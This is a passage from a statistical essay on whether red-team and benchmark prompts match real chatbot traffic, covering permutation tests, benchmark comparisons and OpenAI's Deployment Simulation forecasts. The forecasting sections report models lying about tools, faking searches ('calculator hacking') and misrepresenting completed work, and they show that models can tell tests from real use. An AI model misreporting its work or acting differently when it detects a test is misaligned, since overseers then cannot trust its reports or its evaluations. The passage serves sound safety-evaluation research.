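
A small set also limits how well any test can detect such a difference. If each red-team prompt comes from a distribution within 0.01 of traffic, we can pair it with a draw from traffic that is identical at least 99% of the time. All 50 prompts in a set would equal their partners with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A valid test at the 5% level therefore has power of at most about 5% + 39% = 44%, regardless of its statistic or the size of the traffic sample.

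To make a non-rejection more informative, an evaluator can measure the test's power by taking two samples of traffic, replacing 1%, 5% or 10% of one with prompts of a known kind, and counting how often the test rejects. If the test nearly always detects a 5% share of medical prompts, a non-rejection is good evidence against a difference of that kind and size, but it provides little evidence about uses the evaluator didn't think to add.

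### Equivalence tests

For a distance D and a tolerance θ, the hypotheses of an equivalence test are

H₀: D(Q, P) ≥ θ  against  H₁: D(Q, P) < θ.

A false alarm now means declaring a match when the distance is at least θ, and a valid test does this with probability at most α. Liu and Gandy (2026) explain in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that pharmacologists used such tests early on to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one. Another reason to use them is that Q and P are almost never exactly equal, so a test of Q = P will reject if the samples are large enough.

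Ordinary shuffling can't supply the cutoff for an equivalence test. It mixes the two sets, so it shows how T behaves when the difference is zero, but the cutoff depends on how T behaves when the difference is θ. Suppose 10% of red-team prompts and 20% of traffic prompts are medical, and the tolerance is 10 percentage points. With 100 prompts on each side, the ordinary test at the 5% level fails to reject about half the time, so an evaluator who treats every non-rejection as a match would be wrong about half the time, not 5%. With 20 prompts on each side, the evaluator would be wrong about 86% of the time, because a smaller sample makes the test less likely to detect the difference.

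Liu and Gandy offer two equivalence tests based on MMD. One uses a normal approximation and can produce false matches too often when the tolerance is small, because the estimate of MMD² stops being approximately normal as the true distance approaches zero. The other uses a bootstrap, which estimates the sampling error by resampling the data. In their simulations, the bootstrap test controlled errors better in small samples but had less power.

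A guarantee at every sample size is possible with a concentration inequality, which limits how far an estimate can stray from the truth. For independent prompts and a Gaussian kernel, McDiarmid's inequality implies that, with probability at least 95%,

MMD(Q, P) ≤ estimated MMD + 2.73 × √(1/m + 1/n).

The estimate here is the square root of the earlier formula, with the i = j terms included and denominators of m² and n². The evaluator declares a match if the right side of the inequality is below θ. With 1,000 prompts on each side, the added margin is 0.12. A use that makes up 1% of traffic changes MMD by at most 0.014, so ruling out even the largest such change would take roughly 140,000 prompts on each side. Kim and colleagues likewise complain that ordinary tests with cutoffs from such inequalities tend to be too conservative.

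For a single category, the weighted permutation test gives an exact equivalence test. Suppose the evaluator can accept a selection weight between 1/2 and 2 for medical prompts. They test a weight of 2 against smaller weights and a weight of 1/2 against larger ones, and declare a match if both p-values are at most 0.05. With 10 medical prompts out of 100 on each side, both p-values are about 0.11, so the evaluator can't declare a match even though the shares are identical. With 100 out of 1,000 on each side, both p-values are far below 0.001.

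Nearest-neighbor tests also come in exact and approximate versions. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) counts how many reference points have another reference point as their nearest neighbor in the pool. It calculates the exact mean and variance of this count over all shuffles, but converts them into a p-value using a normal approximation for large samples.

| Method | Null hypothesis | Control of false alarms |
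|---|---|---|
| Category shares, MMD or held-out classifier, with shuffled labels | Q = P | Any sample size, if the prompts are exchangeable |
| Nearest-neighbor count with a normal approximation (Zakharov and colleagues) | Q = P | Large samples |
| MMD or local kernels with a cutoff from resampled normal data (Liu and colleagues; Grosso and colleagues) | Q = P | Approximate |
| MMD with a normal approximation or bootstrap (Liu and Gandy) | MMD ≥ θ | Large samples |
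| MMD with a concentration inequality | MMD ≥ θ | Any sample size, if the prompts are independent |
| Weighted permutations for one category | Weight outside a chosen range | Any sample size, if the prompts are independent |

### Choosing a tolerance

It is hard to say which value of MMD is small enough. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest tolerance at which the test reaches a chosen power, but this depends on the amount of data, not on how much difference a company can accept. An evaluator could instead require red-team prompts to be no further from this month's traffic than last month's traffic is. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measured differences between sets of user prompts in 192 settings and found above-average shifts over time, between user groups and between places.

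A very small MMD limits differences in the averages of functions that change smoothly with the embedding, but it does not bound the difference in failure rates, because a model may refuse one phrasing of a request and answer another with almost the same embedding. Total variation distance bounds this difference, but nobody can show that it is small for free text without further assumptions. Suppose there are 10¹² possible prompts. In one case, users and the red team both draw from all of them with equal probability. In another, users draw only from a random half and the red team only from the other half, so the total variation distance is 1. With 1,000 prompts on each side, the chance that any prompt appears twice is only about two in a million, and without a repeated prompt, nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases.

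An evaluator can avoid these problems by testing the failure rates directly. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 percentage points, and the model fails on none of 3,000 independent red-team prompts and none of 3,000 independent traffic prompts. If the rates differed by at least 0.1 points, one of them would be at least 0.1%, and the chance of no failures in that sample would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The evaluator can therefore declare the rates equivalent at the 5% level. The result applies only to that model and judge, and the test requires running the model on traffic prompts, which already measures the rate the company wants to know.

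### Finding large mismatches

The ordinary test is still worth running because it detects large mismatches with very little data. If nine of ten red-team prompts and none of ten traffic prompts ask for something dangerous, the one-sided p-value is about 0.00006. Twenty prompts are enough in this case to show that the red-team failure rate is not a forecast for all traffic.

The evaluator can use the same calculations to find where the sets differ. With categories, they can see which categories contribute most to the sum. With MMD, they can calculate each prompt's average similarity to the red-team set minus its average similarity to the traffic sample, then read the prompts with the highest and lowest values. For machine-learning data in general, *Failing Loudly* (2018) reduces each observation to fewer numbers, tests for a shift and then picks out the observations that seem overrepresented.

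*Debugging AI With Adversarial Validation* gives a practical version that uses a classifier. It recommends starting with a simple model, such as logistic regression, treating an AUROC of 0.60 or more as a sign of a difference, and checking which features the model relies on. If the most important feature is the word "hypothetically", the team knows what to change. The guide also warns that there may be a difference even if the classifier doesn't find one.

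With large samples, the test may instead reject because of differences that don't matter. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) addresses this by testing whether a new sample is substantively worse than a reference sample, based on how unusual its observations are. This reduces alarms about harmless differences, but it isn't an equivalence test, because the null hypothesis is that the new sample is acceptable. A small sample can therefore pass because the test has little power.

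## Comparisons of benchmark prompts with recorded conversations

Researchers have mostly compared safety prompts with traffic by measuring distances or training classifiers, not by running exact tests. Kaur made the most direct comparison, between two public lists of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400 prompts), and a random sample of 9,089 unique first messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. That dataset contains a million conversations from a public demo of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models.

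### Similarity within benchmarks and to traffic

For TF-IDF, Kaur used word pairs and compressed the result to 100 numbers per prompt. The embeddings came from the model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and had 384 numbers per prompt.

| Average similarity | TF-IDF | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Between prompts in a benchmark | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and traffic | 0.057 | 0.055 |

If the benchmarks and the traffic had the same distribution, the two rows would be about equal. Kaur gives no p-value for the difference, but we can roughly estimate what a permutation test would find. Suppose the similarities are cosines, or dot products of vectors of length 1. The squared distance between the average benchmark vector and the average traffic vector is then the similarity within the benchmark, plus the similarity within traffic, minus twice the similarity between them. The similarity within traffic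 can't be negative, so with TF-IDF the squared distance is at least 0.18 − 2 × 0.057 = 0.066. Shuffling individual prompts would give an average squared distance of at most about 1/400 + 1/9,089, or 0.003. Even if a benchmark had only 50 independent prompts, that average would be about 0.02. The test would almost certainly reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same, which is unsurprising because the benchmarks consist of harmful requests and most of the traffic doesn't.

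Kaur also computed MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets of prompts onto many random lines and measures how far apart they are on each. The distances from benchmark to traffic were 0.014 to 0.020, and those between the two benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks cover a narrow, partly redundant region of adversarial prompts and don't approximate deployment even when combined.

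An exact test would be more useful for these distances because an estimated Wasserstein distance is above zero even for two samples from the same source, and it tends to be larger for small samples. The comparison between benchmarks uses only 920 prompts, so more of that distance could be noise, and shuffling the prompts between the two samples would show how much.

Duplicates also complicate the comparison. Kaur removed repeated queries from the traffic but used all 520 AdvBench prompts. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that over 45% of those prompts were nearly identical to another prompt in the set, at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school math problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, 16% at the same threshold.

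Golchin and Wetter also argue that real attackers rarely use openly incriminating phrases such as "without getting caught", which are common in these benchmarks. This may be true of skilled attackers, but they compared the benchmarks with math problems, not recorded attacks. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) quotes some LMSYS-Chat-1M users who were just as blunt, filling in a template that asked the model to say something harmful in various situations.

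### From a clean benchmark to traffic

If a model answers all 520 AdvBench prompts safely, and the prompts are independent draws from a distribution Q, then the harm rate under Q is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. By Kaur's argument about Q and P, this bound alone does not limit the harm rate in traffic. For example, the prompts on which the model causes harm could have probability 0.01% under Q and 99% under P. A sample of 520 prompts from Q would then contain none of them about 95% of the time, even though the model would fail on nearly all traffic.

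One assumption that would link the two is that no prompt is more than B times as common in traffic as it is under Q. In that case,

E_P[h] = Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ B × Σ Q(x)h(x) = B × E_Q[h].

With B = 10, the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. Assuming instead that the total variation distance is at most δ adds δ to the bound.

Both assumptions are hard to defend for a hand-written benchmark. If traffic includes any prompt that the benchmark's writers would never write, no finite B is large enough. Embedding distances don't provide B or δ. Kaur claims only that the measured gap makes it risky to assume the link.

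### Scoring realism by perplexity

Some red teams try to make their prompts resemble real ones. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, describe an automated attacker and a "fidelity" score for its prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share. They then used it to calculate each prompt's perplexity,

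PPL = exp(−average log-probability per token),

which is low when the model finds the text predictable. The fidelity score is the perplexity of real prompts divided by that of generated prompts, averaged over the categories of harmful content.

The scores in the main experiments ranged from 0.433 to 0.553, so the generated prompts had roughly twice the perplexity of real ones. Training the attacker to prefer predictable prompts raised the score from 0.433 to 0.553, but the average attack success rate fell from 56.2% to 50.9%, and the number of distinct topics per category fell from about 182 to 169.

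Even a score of 1 wouldn't show that the distributions are equal. Suppose traffic consists of 1,000 equally common prompts of the same length, and the language model has learned this distribution perfectly. The prompts then all have the same perplexity, so a red team that sends only one of them gets a score of 1. More generally, a red team can compensate for unusual prompts by including some very predictable ones. Since Hu and colleagues also train their attacker on the score, an improvement may come partly from the attacker learning which text GPT-2 predicts well.

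Low scores are also hard to interpret. Real users' harmful requests may be less predictable than their other prompts, so an evaluator would need to score some real harmful requests for comparison. If GPT-2 was trained on the real prompts in the calculation, their perplexity would be lower than that of new prompts from the same users. An evaluator could avoid this by holding out some real prompts from training and using the difference in average perplexity between them and the benchmark prompts as the statistic in a permutation test. But that test would detect only differences in predictability.

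### Harmful requests and collected jailbreaks

LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly contains ordinary use, so Kaur's measurements don't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to measure this. Other researchers have used partial substitutes.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts 200 harmful prompts into the 14 categories of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier. The first 140, ten per category, come mostly from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, with eight from LMSYS-Chat-1M to fill gaps. The other 60 come from the harmful prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Forty-four of these 60 fall into the categories of hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. None are about elections, intellectual property or weapons of mass destruction, although each of these categories has ten SORRY-Bench prompts.

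These counts suggest a large mismatch between what benchmark authors and users ask for, but the 200 prompts are unsuitable for a permutation test. Quotas determined the SORRY-Bench counts. The selection also capped the largest LMSYS categories, so users' harmful requests are probably even more concentrated in those categories than the counts suggest. A permutation test would need a random sample from each source.

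*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) combines 3,900 jailbreaks with 19,650 harmless queries from WildChat, covering February to December 2023. Some of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on them. For each day, the researchers sampled these in proportion to their net votes, which reflect how much people liked a jailbreak, not how often anyone sent it to a model. Piet and colleagues say that testing on a provider's own traffic would be most accurate, but that privacy restrictions make it infeasible.

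Attacks also changed quickly in their data. A detector trained on the first month initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. A red-team set that matched the attacks of early 2023 would probably not have matched those at the end of the year.

### Public conversations as samples of traffic

Public collections of conversations don't match each other either. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained classifiers to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from. After they removed duplicates and telltale markers and hid the model's answers, accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. When the task was only to tell WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M, accuracy was 78.7%, and it was still 74.9% after Suh and Chang matched the two collections on topic, task type, length and how users followed up.

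The classifier accuracy of 78.7% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.57 between the two collections. Any third distribution is therefore at least 0.28 away from one of them. No set of red-team conversations can match both, so an evaluator who reports a match with "traffic" has to say which collection it matches.

Consent is one reason for these differences. WildChat's creators offered free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, and asked users to consent twice to the release of their conversations (*AI Fiction in the Wild*, 2026). Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat users behave more like the most active users of Bing Copilot than like typical ones. Requests to write text rose from 22.8% to 55.3% of WildChat conversations over the period they studied, a much larger share than in Copilot. *ShareChat* (2025) instead collects conversations that people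 shared through public links. Users' behavior is therefore not affected by knowing that researchers are watching, but people probably share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable. Over 70% of ShareChat's conversations are with ChatGPT and less than 1% are with Claude.

Filtering matters even more for red teaming. The public version of WildChat-4.8M leaves out conversations that a moderation system flagged, although a restricted version keeps them, as Kireyev notes. In the weighted test's terms, flagged conversations have a selection weight of zero. A permutation test could therefore reject a red-team set copied from real attacks on the same chatbot. However, some attacks get past the filters. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) excludes conversations flagged as toxic, but many of the longest remaining prompts were jailbreak attempts.

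Privacy redaction also leaves traces in recorded conversations. Suh and Chang found placeholders for names in 28.2% of LMSYS conversations. Red-team prompts normally contain none, so a classifier could distinguish the two sets by the placeholders alone. The evaluator should remove the placeholders or apply the same redaction to both sets.

Hicke and Tomlinson's copy of WildChat-4.8M ends in July 2025, so it doesn't cover how people use newer models. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no timestamps, so a permutation test can't restrict shuffling to data from the same week.

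Comparing whole conversations instead of prompts introduces another difference, because the answers reveal which model wrote them. When Suh and Chang left the answers visible, accuracy on three collections rose from 72.5% to 94.2%. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 deployment transcripts, and the models achieved an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89. But in a separate experiment on deployment transcripts, the model that generated a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. The evaluation and deployment sets also differed in type of work, since agents that carry out tasks such as coding produced 24% of the evaluation transcripts and 44% of the deployment transcripts. A permutation test on these data should shuffle labels only among transcripts with the same model and type of work.

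### Choosing what to shuffle

A search of preprints found no published exact test of red-team prompts against deployment traffic. The closest match was *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), which uses a permutation test to check whether changing a prompt changes a model's answers. Exchangeability is easier to justify there because an evaluator can generate any number of independent answers to each prompt, whereas no one can generate more independent prompts for a finished benchmark.

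Because of the duplicates that Golchin and Wetter found in benchmarks, the evaluator should shuffle families of similar prompts or keep one prompt from each family. For the automated prompts in WildChat, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) groups those with the same first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. Keeping only one would be safer for a permutation test.

The evaluator also has to account for repeated users. Kireyev estimated how a refusal affects whether people continue a conversation, using a pool of about 30,000 risky WildChat conversations from 10,130 users. Allowing for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times as large, so for that estimate the pool was only as informative as about 700 independent conversations.

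WildChat identifies users by a scrambled version of their IP address, but several people can share an address and one person can use several. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so Kireyev could group only near-identical prompts there. An evaluator can still use a random sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations, but the conclusion applies only to that log, not to a wider population of users.

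The most useful test with existing data would probably compare a benchmark with the flagged conversations in the restricted version of WildChat:

1. Run the same moderation system on the benchmark, and keep only the prompts that it flags.
2. Take one random first message from each user and one random prompt from each benchmark family.
3. Calculate embeddings with a model that was not trained on either set.
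4. Shuffle the labels 999 times, and compare the real MMD with the shuffled values.

A rejection would show that the benchmark differs from harmful requests on that chatbot, which Kaur's comparison with ordinary use cannot show. It would not prove that the benchmark differs from attacks on other services, or from attacks that the moderation system misses. The guarantee would also require the benchmark's families to be independent, which is doubtful if one small team wrote them all.

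## Evidence from replaying conversations of deployed models

A company with its own logs can skip the comparison of prompts and check directly whether failure rates carry over from one set of conversations to another. OpenAI did this with a method called Deployment Simulation, which Williams and colleagues published in June 2026. They replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a new model, used the answers to forecast how often the model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with what happened after release. The method works as follows:

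1. Sample user messages from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to the sampled message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have a grader, here the model GPT-5 Thinking, check that answer for each known kind of misbehavior. The share of answers that misbehave in a given way is the forecast.
4. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real answers.

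The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample leaves out much of OpenAI's traffic, including business accounts, the API, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and users who don't share their data. People who plan to misuse a model may well be more common in the excluded traffic.

### Forecasts from replay and from Challenging Prompts

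OpenAI already had an evaluation called Challenging Prompts, made up of prompts from real traffic that had made earlier models fail. Because OpenAI selected these prompts by past failure, with unknown weights, the failure rate on them is not itself a forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results from both methods. The comparison is informative because both start from real conversations and differ mainly in how OpenAI selected those conversations.

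Williams and colleagues first tested whether each method could predict if a misbehavior would become more or less common with the next model. Nine categories of disallowed content over three releases gave 27 cases, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Over all 27 cases, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

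Much of this advantage comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. None of the four models failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the evaluation predicted no change. Without extremism, the score is nine out of ten against seven for Challenging Prompts. Still, the extremism misses show a weakness of a selected set, because real users did get extremist content from these models, at rates that changed between releases.

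For GPT-5.4, the researchers also forecast the rates themselves in 20 categories. The simplest alternative is to assume that every rate stays where it was with the previous model, GPT-5.2. Six of the categories show how mixed the results were:

| Misbehavior (per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
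| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while the old rate would have been off by a factor of about three.

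OpenAI's blog post on the method gives a median error of 1.5-fold across all the releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the median error over the 20 categories is also about 1.5-fold, but using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction gives about the same median error. The post describes the largest errors as "roughly 10x larger", presumably than the median. That would make them about 15-fold, so the paper's figure of 21 is preferable.

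### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues registered two statistical tests in advance. For each category, they calculated how improbable the observed number of failures was under the forecasts from Deployment Simulation and Challenging Prompts, and took the difference. They then tried every way of flipping the signs of these differences, as Fisher did with Darwin's maize data. Nine categories give 2⁹ = 512 sign patterns, and 24 of them favored Deployment Simulation at least as strongly as the observed pattern, so p = 24/512 ≈ 0.047.

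The same test gave p = 0.66 when comparing Deployment Simulation with the previous model's rates. Deployment Simulation's forecasts were better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study does not support the hypothesis that it forecasts better than the previous model's rates.

OpenAI's post calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, but the paper describes two sets. The team filed the first on March 6, before the release, then improved the replay and filed the second on April 20. By then GPT-5.4 was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes, and correcting them made both comparisons less favorable to the method.

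| Version | p-value against previous rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed after release, before the team saw outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Because of the late corrections, Williams and colleagues say that the final p-value of 0.047 is not confirmatory. The sign-flip test also can't rely on random assignment, as it could in a randomized experiment. It assumes that if the two methods are equally good, each category is as likely to favor one as the other, independently of the rest. A flaw in the replay could break this independence by affecting many categories at once, and the forecasts were too low in eight of the 11 categories of disallowed content.

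Deployment Simulation did better in the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasting more accurately than the previous rate in eight of them. But this comparison favors the method, because the previous rate is a poor forecast in categories that changed a lot. The researchers could identify those categories only after the release.

### Changed prompts and imperfect replay

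A forecast can go wrong because users send the new model different prompts, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own traffic. Let A be its failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, B its failure rate on replays of its own conversations, and C its actual rate. Then

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

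A/B reflects only the change in prompts, and B/C reflects only the imperfect replay. The change in prompts never shifted a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. The largest error therefore arose mostly where the prompts matched perfectly, so a permutation test on the prompts could never have found it. The researchers suspect the cause was a difference between the software they used to generate answers and the software ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed that difference.

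The factor of 2.5 is some of the best available evidence on how much ordinary changes in traffic affect failure rates. It covers a gap of only a few months and users of similar products, so it doesn't indicate how much failure rates on red-team prompts would differ from those in traffic.

Replaying a model's own conversations also allows an exact test of the replay, because each opening has both a real answer and a replayed one. If the replay is perfect, swapping the two answers changes no probabilities, regardless of how the company chose the openings or how many came from the same user. Suppose exactly one of the two answers fails for ten openings, and the real answer is the one that fails in nine of them. The two-sided p-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.02. The test compares only the answers, since both follow the same prompts.

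OpenAI used approximate tests instead in its later system card for GPT-5.6. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own traffic, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behavior, such as misrepresenting completed work. Several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be noise. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay too much.

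The same system card compares replays by GPT-5.6 Sol with replays by GPT-5.5, using Fisher's exact test at the 10% level in each category. Two kinds of disallowed content changed significantly. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and harmful answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI didn't correct for the number of categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories would look changed by chance.

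Failure rates also changed while a single model was in use. In the median category, rates varied more between weeks of one deployment than from one model to the next, but the categories that varied most changed more between models. Changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's system prompt during a deployment probably explain part of the weekly variation. Some of it could also be noise, because GPT-5.2's 200,000 conversations cover about seven weeks, or 27,000 a week, and a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice in a sample of that size.

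Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. The changes in Bing Copilot's traffic also suggest this.

### Asking a model whether a conversation is a test

Williams and colleagues also ran something close to a two-sample test. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify each complete conversation as real use or an evaluation. GPT-5.2 had also written the answers in every conversation, so the identity of the answering model couldn't reveal the source.

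| Source | Conversations | Classified as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 300,000 | 5.38% |
| Deployment Simulation | 224,000 | 5.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating on a task) | 1,000 | 100.00% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 3,000 | 100.00% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 360 | 98.89% |
| MonorepoBench (private programming tasks) | 809 | 99.51% |

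Let A now be the set of conversations that GPT-5.2 classifies as tests. The total variation distance between an evaluation and real traffic is at least the difference in their probabilities of A, so it is at least 0.93 for every traditional evaluation. Five conversations from each side would usually be enough to detect this difference, since five "test" labels against none give a one-sided permutation p-value of 1/252.

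Only some of these evaluations resemble red teaming. SWE-Bench and AIME measure ability, so we wouldn't expect them to look like ordinary conversations. GPT-5.2's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A jailbreak written as a casual chat would probably be harder for it to classify. Challenging Prompts, which come from real traffic, were not part of this comparison.

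The more interesting comparison is between real and replayed conversations. The shares differ by only 0.26 percentage points. If the conversations are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0527 × 0.9473 × (1/300,000 + 1/224,000)) = 0.00062,

where 0.0527 is the combined share classified as tests. The difference is therefore about 4.2 standard errors, and the two-sided p-value is around 0.00003. A test of Q = P would clearly reject, although OpenAI's post says that models don't seem able to distinguish the two sources.

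Repeated users would increase the standard error, but the design effect would have to be about 4.5 to bring the difference below 1.96 standard errors. That seems unlikely for a uniform sample from a service as large as ChatGPT. If the real and replayed conversations share many openings, the correct standard error is probably smaller, and the evidence for a difference is stronger.

Yet the mismatch is tiny in practice. A classifier using only these labels would tell real conversations from replayed ones with 50.13% accuracy, and the two sets would pass an equivalence test on the same labels with a tolerance of one percentage point. The labels record only whether a conversation looked like a test, so they do not rule out larger differences. A classifier trained to separate real conversations from replayed ones might do much better.

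Real conversations and replays also differ on two other measures. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replays, a gap of about four standard errors by the same calculation. It discussed how someone might be overseeing or grading the model in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replays, a gap of about five standard errors. Both gaps are small in absolute terms, but the factor of 2.6 in the first would matter to someone forecasting how often a model's reasoning will mention a test.

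A coding agent runs commands and changes files, so a replay needs another model to simulate the results. To test the simulation, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original code, past tool results and other records.

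However, the team had spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator and the judge. As with prompts that an employee edits until they pass a test, a new judge could still detect differences that the old one missed. In the GPT-5.6 system card, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongly identified the simulated continuation as the real one 42% of the time.

### Replaying WildChat

People outside OpenAI can't replay its private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

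The WildChat conversations were two to three years older than the traffic and came from volunteers using earlier models. A permutation test on a few thousand prompts from each source would almost certainly reject the hypothesis that they match. Yet for most categories, the forecasts were within a factor of three on average, which is close enough to tell a common failure from a rare one. A set of conversations can therefore be useful for forecasting even if the test rejects it. Forecasts this close are also not evidence that the two sources are exchangeable.

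Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report somewhat larger errors, about threefold on average. They attribute small differences from the paper to using additional models, GPT-5 and the older o3. Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader, as an outside auditor would usually have to, raised the average error for misaligned behavior from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold in their analysis and from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold in the paper.

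WildChat did much worse on six categories that mostly concern agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Short chats from 2023 and 2024 contain few situations in which an agent can go wrong. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in these six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. This figure and the overall figure of three can't both be ordinary averages, because no error factor can be below 1 and the average over all 19 categories would therefore be above 12. The threefold figure is probably an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives extreme errors less influence.

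They also used a permutation test to check whether WildChat ranks models correctly. In each of 18 categories, they ranked five models once by failure rate on WildChat and once by failure rate in real traffic. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 means the same order, with p = 0.00002. Five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, so shuffling them the same way in every category could not give a p-value below 1/120, or about 0.008. The test must have treated the categories as independent. If one model is better than another at most things, the categories are related, and the reported p-value is too small.

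Rankings of models may carry over to deployment even when the test prompts look nothing like traffic. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge the answers of 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses synthetic conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may partly measure general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions. If rankings do carry over, a company could use a red-team set to choose the safer of two models, but it would still not know how often either one fails in deployment.

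### Rare failures and attacks that respond to the model

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no examples about 37% of the time.

The search for new kinds of misbehavior had a higher threshold. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations, and that there were at most ten such kinds. A misbehavior that occurs once in 35,000 conversations should appear about 20 times, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's traffic, so under these assumptions any new misbehavior occurred less than once in 35,000 conversations. The evidence that the audit works is limited. It comes mainly from calculator hacking, which an audit of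 replays would have found before the release of GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking was fairly common.

Serious attacks could be far rarer. To find them, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling kinds of conversations where failures are more likely, then correcting for the selection. The company would know the selection weights, so the weighted permutation test would apply. But reweighting can't recover attacks that depend on a new feature, such as a tool the old model didn't have, because old traffic contains none of them.

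Replay also prevents attackers from adapting to the new model. A replayed jailbreak is a transfer attack, and the replay stops after the new model's first answer. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but the researchers were forecasting overall failure rates, to which persistent attackers may contribute very little.
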